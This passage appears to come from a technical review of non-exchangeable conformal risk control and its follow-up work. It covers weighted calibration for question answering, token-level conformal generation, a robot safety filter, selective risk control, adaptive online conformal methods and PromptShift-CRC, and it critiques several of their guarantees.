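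The loss is 1 minus the best F1 score between any candidate in the set and any reference answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. If the reference is "Honolulu, Hawaii" and the best candidate is "Hawaii", the shares are 1 and 1/2, so F1 is 2/3 and the loss is 1/3. Angelopoulos and colleagues had chosen α = 0.3 because sets at that level usually contain a nearly correct answer.

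Farinhas and colleagues use a model designed for semantic search to convert every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They weight each calibration question by the dot product of its embedding with that of the test question, so each test question has its own λ̂. The proof requires weights between 0 and 1, but a dot product can be any number, and they do not explain how they kept the weights in that range.

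They split the data at random into 2,500 calibration and 1,110 test questions, 1,000 times. The risk was about 0.30 for both methods. The weighted method's sets had 23.0 answers on average, about 6.5% fewer than CRC's 24.6. The standard deviations across splits were 1.47 and 1.83, so the difference is about as large as the usual variation between splits.

The splits are random, so the calibration and test questions are exchangeable and CRC's guarantee fully applies. The experiment therefore tests efficiency rather than protection against drift. A plausible reason for the smaller sets is that a threshold based on similar questions can be lower for difficult topics and higher for easy ones, while CRC uses one threshold for all questions.

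On their conference poster, Farinhas and colleagues describe these weights as relaxing the assumption that weights do not depend on the data. Theorem 1 does not cover such weights. Following Barber and colleagues, they replace its sum with

E[Σ w̃_i · d_TV(Z, Z^i | w_1, …, w_n)],

in which each distance compares the distributions of Z and Z^i given the weights. This change can remove the guarantee even for exchangeable data, because the weights carry information about which question is the test question.

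If the weights vary continuously with similarity, they determine exactly how similar each calibration question is to the question in the test position. Swapping the test question with question i puts a different question in that position, and its similarities to the remaining questions almost certainly don't match those values. Conditional on the weights, the distributions before and after the swap therefore don't overlap, so every distance is 1 and the gap term is 1 − w̃_{n+1}. With α = 0.3, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous when the normalized calibration weights sum to more than 0.7.

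Farinhas and colleagues write that the experiment shows the new bound to be "still useful in practice", but they measured the risk, not the bound. The stronger form of the theorem, which compares only the lists of losses, might give a smaller bound, since it is much harder to tell from the losses which questions changed places.

Coarser weights avoid the problem. If a calibration question has a weight of 1 when it is on the same topic as the test question and 0 otherwise, swapping two questions on the same topic does not change any weights. For exchangeable data, the distances with nonzero weight are then zero, and the risk is at most α. Barber and colleagues, who predicted changes in county votes at the 2020 US presidential election, instead based their weights on side information about the counties from 2016, which was available before any 2020 votes came in.

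## What later researchers took up, changed and tested

### Text generation, one token at a time

Three of the paper's four authors soon carried weighted calibration over to generated text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so successive steps are not exchangeable. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, build a prediction set for each token and draw the token from that set:

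1. Run the model over texts with known continuations. At each position, store its hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. Also store a score, the total probability of the tokens the model ranks at least as high as the correct one.
2. During generation, find the 100 stored states nearest to the current one.
3. Give each neighbour the weight exp(−d²/τ), where d is its distance and τ is a constant tuned on the calibration data.
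4. Compute the weighted conformal threshold q̂ from the neighbours' scores, and keep the tokens within it.

This method controls only coverage, not other losses.

Ulmer and colleagues measured coverage by feeding reference texts to the models and checking whether each set contained the next reference token. The target was 90%. In translation, the nearest-neighbour method's coverage ranged from 82.5% to 91.3%. For German to English with the smaller of two models, it covered 83.3% of tokens with sets that held 17% of the vocabulary on average. Nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability, covered 92.1% with sets averaging 48% of the vocabulary, and an earlier conformal method covered 99.5% with sets averaging 94%. With models that continue English web text, the nearest-neighbour method exceeded the target, covering between 93.5% and 96.9%. The quality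 of the generated text hardly differed between the sampling methods.

Ulmer and colleagues cite the question-answering experiment as evidence that the bound remains useful when weights depend on the data. Their own translation results support this only weakly, since coverage fell short by up to 7.5 points and they could not estimate the gap term. Their printed bound also replaces the swap distance with the distance between the distributions of single examples. This can understate the gap term, and for dependent data such as successive tokens it can miss the gap entirely, as in the circle example.

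Farinhas, Zerva and Martins also wrote a survey with two colleagues, *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos et al., 2024). It lists non-exchangeable data as an open challenge for text generation, because the gap is hard to quantify and good strategies for choosing weights are hard to find.

### A robot among pedestrians

The most direct application so far is in robotics. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) start from a standard safety filter, which blocks any action that would bring the robot too close to a person. Because the filter relies on predictions of how people will move, it needs a margin λ for prediction error. The loss is the amount by which the error in a computed safety value exceeds λ. The researchers simulate many encounters, apply the weighted rule with geometric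 weights and α = 0.01, and train a small neural network to predict the resulting margin λ̂ from the robot's situation. The robot uses this prediction at run time.

They tested the filter in simulated crowds, with a pedestrian model trained on real recordings, in five layouts with 100 runs each:

| Filter | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction error | 38.8% | 96.4% |
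| One fixed conformal margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin predicted at each step | 3.0% | 84.8% |

These results show that a margin that adapts to the situation is useful, but Gonzales and colleagues did not test ordinary CRC, so it is unclear whether the weights helped. The weights are also an odd choice here because the calibration data for step k run from step k to the end of the encounter, so giving the latest steps the most weight favours those furthest from k.

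The formal guarantee is weaker than the collision rates suggest. Theorem 1 applies to λ̂, not to a network's estimate of it. Gonzales and colleagues also need a probability of safety, which their theorem derives from a bound on expected loss by adding (α + gap)/γ to the margin, where γ is the permitted probability of failure at each step. With their α of 0.01, 99% safety requires γ = 0.01 and an addition of at least 1, in the units of the safety value. They instead set γ to 0.99, for which the theorem guarantees only a 1% probability of safety at each step, and their printed algorithm adds nothing to the predicted margin.

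Other papers cite this one only in passing. For example, *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) cites it for the definition of exchangeability and then assumes exchangeable data.

### Other losses, abstention and measurable drift

Like CRC, the weighted rule needs a loss that never rises with λ. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026), which cites *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* among the extensions of CRC, examines what happens without that condition when the user picks λ from a finite list. An unsafe value can then look safe by luck. Suppose α is 0.3, there are 20 calibration examples, and every λ except the most cautious gives a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Each unsafe λ passes CRC's test with probability 0.02. With 10 unsafe values the risk is 0.09, because the rule usually reaches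 the safe one, but with 100 it is 0.44, which is above α.

For independent draws from one distribution, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that if the most cautious λ has a risk of at most α, the risk of CRC's rule exceeds α by at most order √(log m / n), where m is the number of λ values and n is the number of calibration examples. They also show that no better rate is possible for this rule. With 100 values of λ and a loss between 0 and 1, the excess is at most 0.056 for 1,000 calibration examples and 0.018 for 10,000. A user can restore the original limit by subtracting this amount from α in advance. Aldirawi and colleagues extend the analysis to shifted data with importance weights, the likelihood ratios used in CRC's Proposition 3, rather than fixed weights.

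Systems that may decline to answer need a guarantee about the answers they do give. Suppose a system answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong. If an abstention counts as zero loss, the risk is only 0.1, although half of the answers users see are wrong. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected loss among answered inputs and ensure that the system answers often enough. They note that non-exchangeable CRC covers only non-selective risks. Their own certificate requires independent draws from one distribution, and they leave non-exchangeable data to future work.

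Other work from 2026 tries to make the effect of drift measurable, but relies on further assumptions. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), on AI agents that use tools, replaces total variation with Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The bound assumes that risk changes smoothly with this distance, and the paper describes its guarantee as approximate. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds at every calibration size at once, but assumes that the importance weights are known. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) bounds the effect of estimating such weights, and concludes that some kinds of shift can be detected only by checking labelled data.

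*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) argues that correcting for a new mix of scans may not be enough, because the relation between a scan and its correct labels can change too. Theorem 1 of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* allows for such a change, but a hospital would still need its own labelled scans to check the risk.

### Correcting the threshold after each error

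The main rival approach uses feedback. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. The method keeps a working error level α_t, which starts at α. At each step it builds a prediction set at that level, waits for the true answer, and then updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is now a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.018, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.002. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

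If the level falls below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Because the level stays bounded, the observed miss rate after T steps is within (max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(Tγ) of α for any sequence of data. In this example, that bound is 0.046 after 1,000 steps and 0.0046 after 10,000. Feldman and colleagues extended online control to other losses in 2023.

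This guarantee has no unknown gap term, but it applies to a long-run average instead of the next example. A method could satisfy it by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Misses can also cluster. In this example, the miss rate is 20% over any 120 steps in which the level falls by 0.24.

Online methods also need the true answer soon after each prediction. An electricity company learns the actual transfer within the half-hour, but the operator of a question-answering system may never find out whether an answer was right. Because online methods respond only after errors have occurred, *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) prefers weights, which can reflect the current state of the market before a loss happens. Gonzales and colleagues likewise wanted a guarantee for each step of the robot's path, rather than one that holds only on average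 over time.

### PromptShift-CRC: weights and feedback together

A user who gets quick feedback can combine weights with online updates. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, test whether the weights add anything to the updates. They do not cite Farinhas and colleagues, but their weights resemble those in the earlier paper's question-answering experiment. Their method weights past prompts to a language model by how similar their embeddings are to that of the current prompt. When the current prompt is unlike earlier ones, the method puts more weight on the most recent prompts. The online update then adjusts the level.

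The long-run guarantee holds for any weights, because its proof uses only the update. Overall coverage therefore cannot show whether one weighting scheme is better than another. Opoku and Banahene also measured the miss rate just after a shift. On five kinds of synthetic data with abrupt changes, each run 30 times with a target of 10%, the miss rates were:

| Calibration weights | Overall, no update | After a shift, no update | Overall, with update | After a shift, with update |
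|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, recent window | 14.6% | 31.1% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Similarity | 14.0% | 29.5% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| Similarity and recency (PromptShift-CRC) | 12.1% | 21.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |

With the update, the choice of weights made little difference. A shorter recent window with equal weights had a miss rate of 8.8% after a shift, slightly better than PromptShift-CRC.

To allow for differences in caution between methods, Opoku and Banahene tested equal weights with five window lengths and plotted the miss rate after a shift against the average threshold. The curve shows the miss rate a user can get at each average threshold by changing only the window length. On the synthetic data, PromptShift-CRC's miss rate ranged from 0.0055 below the curve to 0.0015 above it.

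PromptShift-CRC showed no clearer advantage on the outputs of real models. Opoku and Banahene used small models on MMLU (exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and RealToxicityPrompts (text openings that may lead to toxic continuations). PromptShift-CRC stayed within 0.0020 of the curve in all eight main settings. On MMLU and TruthfulQA at the 10% level, the score that the threshold must reach hardly differed between groups of questions, so weighting had little to correct. That score differed greatly on RealToxicityPrompts, but a long window with equal weights did as well as PromptShift-CRC.

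One reason is that the similarity weights were nearly equal, so the 768 past prompts had an effective sample size of about 727. Sharper weights, which reduced this to 67, brought no consistent gain. One variant was about 0.005 below the curve on RealToxicityPrompts, but Opoku and Banahene made 146 such comparisons and treat this result only as something to investigate further. DtACI, a published online method that combines several step sizes, matched or beat PromptShift-CRC in most settings.

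The finding that weights add little does not apply to the method of Farinhas and colleagues, which has no online update and must rely on its weights. The results without the update are closer to that method, since a recent window and similarity weights are both forms of weighted calibration. In those results, the weights made more difference, but every version missed the target, by up to 21 points after a shift. With feedback, the versions met the target on the same data. The 2024 experiments lacked this comparison with online methods, which favours feedback where feedback is available. The comparison covers only the miscoverage loss, though, and Opoku and Banahene did not test geometric weights.

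Their theory does provide a way to avoid the 2024 method's problem with data-dependent similarity weights. Opoku and Banahene condition on all the prompts, so the weights are fixed and only the scores are random. If the scores are independent given the prompts, the miss probability at a fixed level is at most α plus twice the weighted sum of the distances between each past prompt's score distribution and the current prompt's. Conditioning on the prompts also works for other monotone losses, by applying Theorem 1 to the losses alone.

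This bound is useful only if scores vary for a given prompt. When the prompt almost determines the score, as when the question and reference answer are fixed and the model always responds the same way, two prompts with different scores are at a distance of 1 and the bound can again be vacuous.
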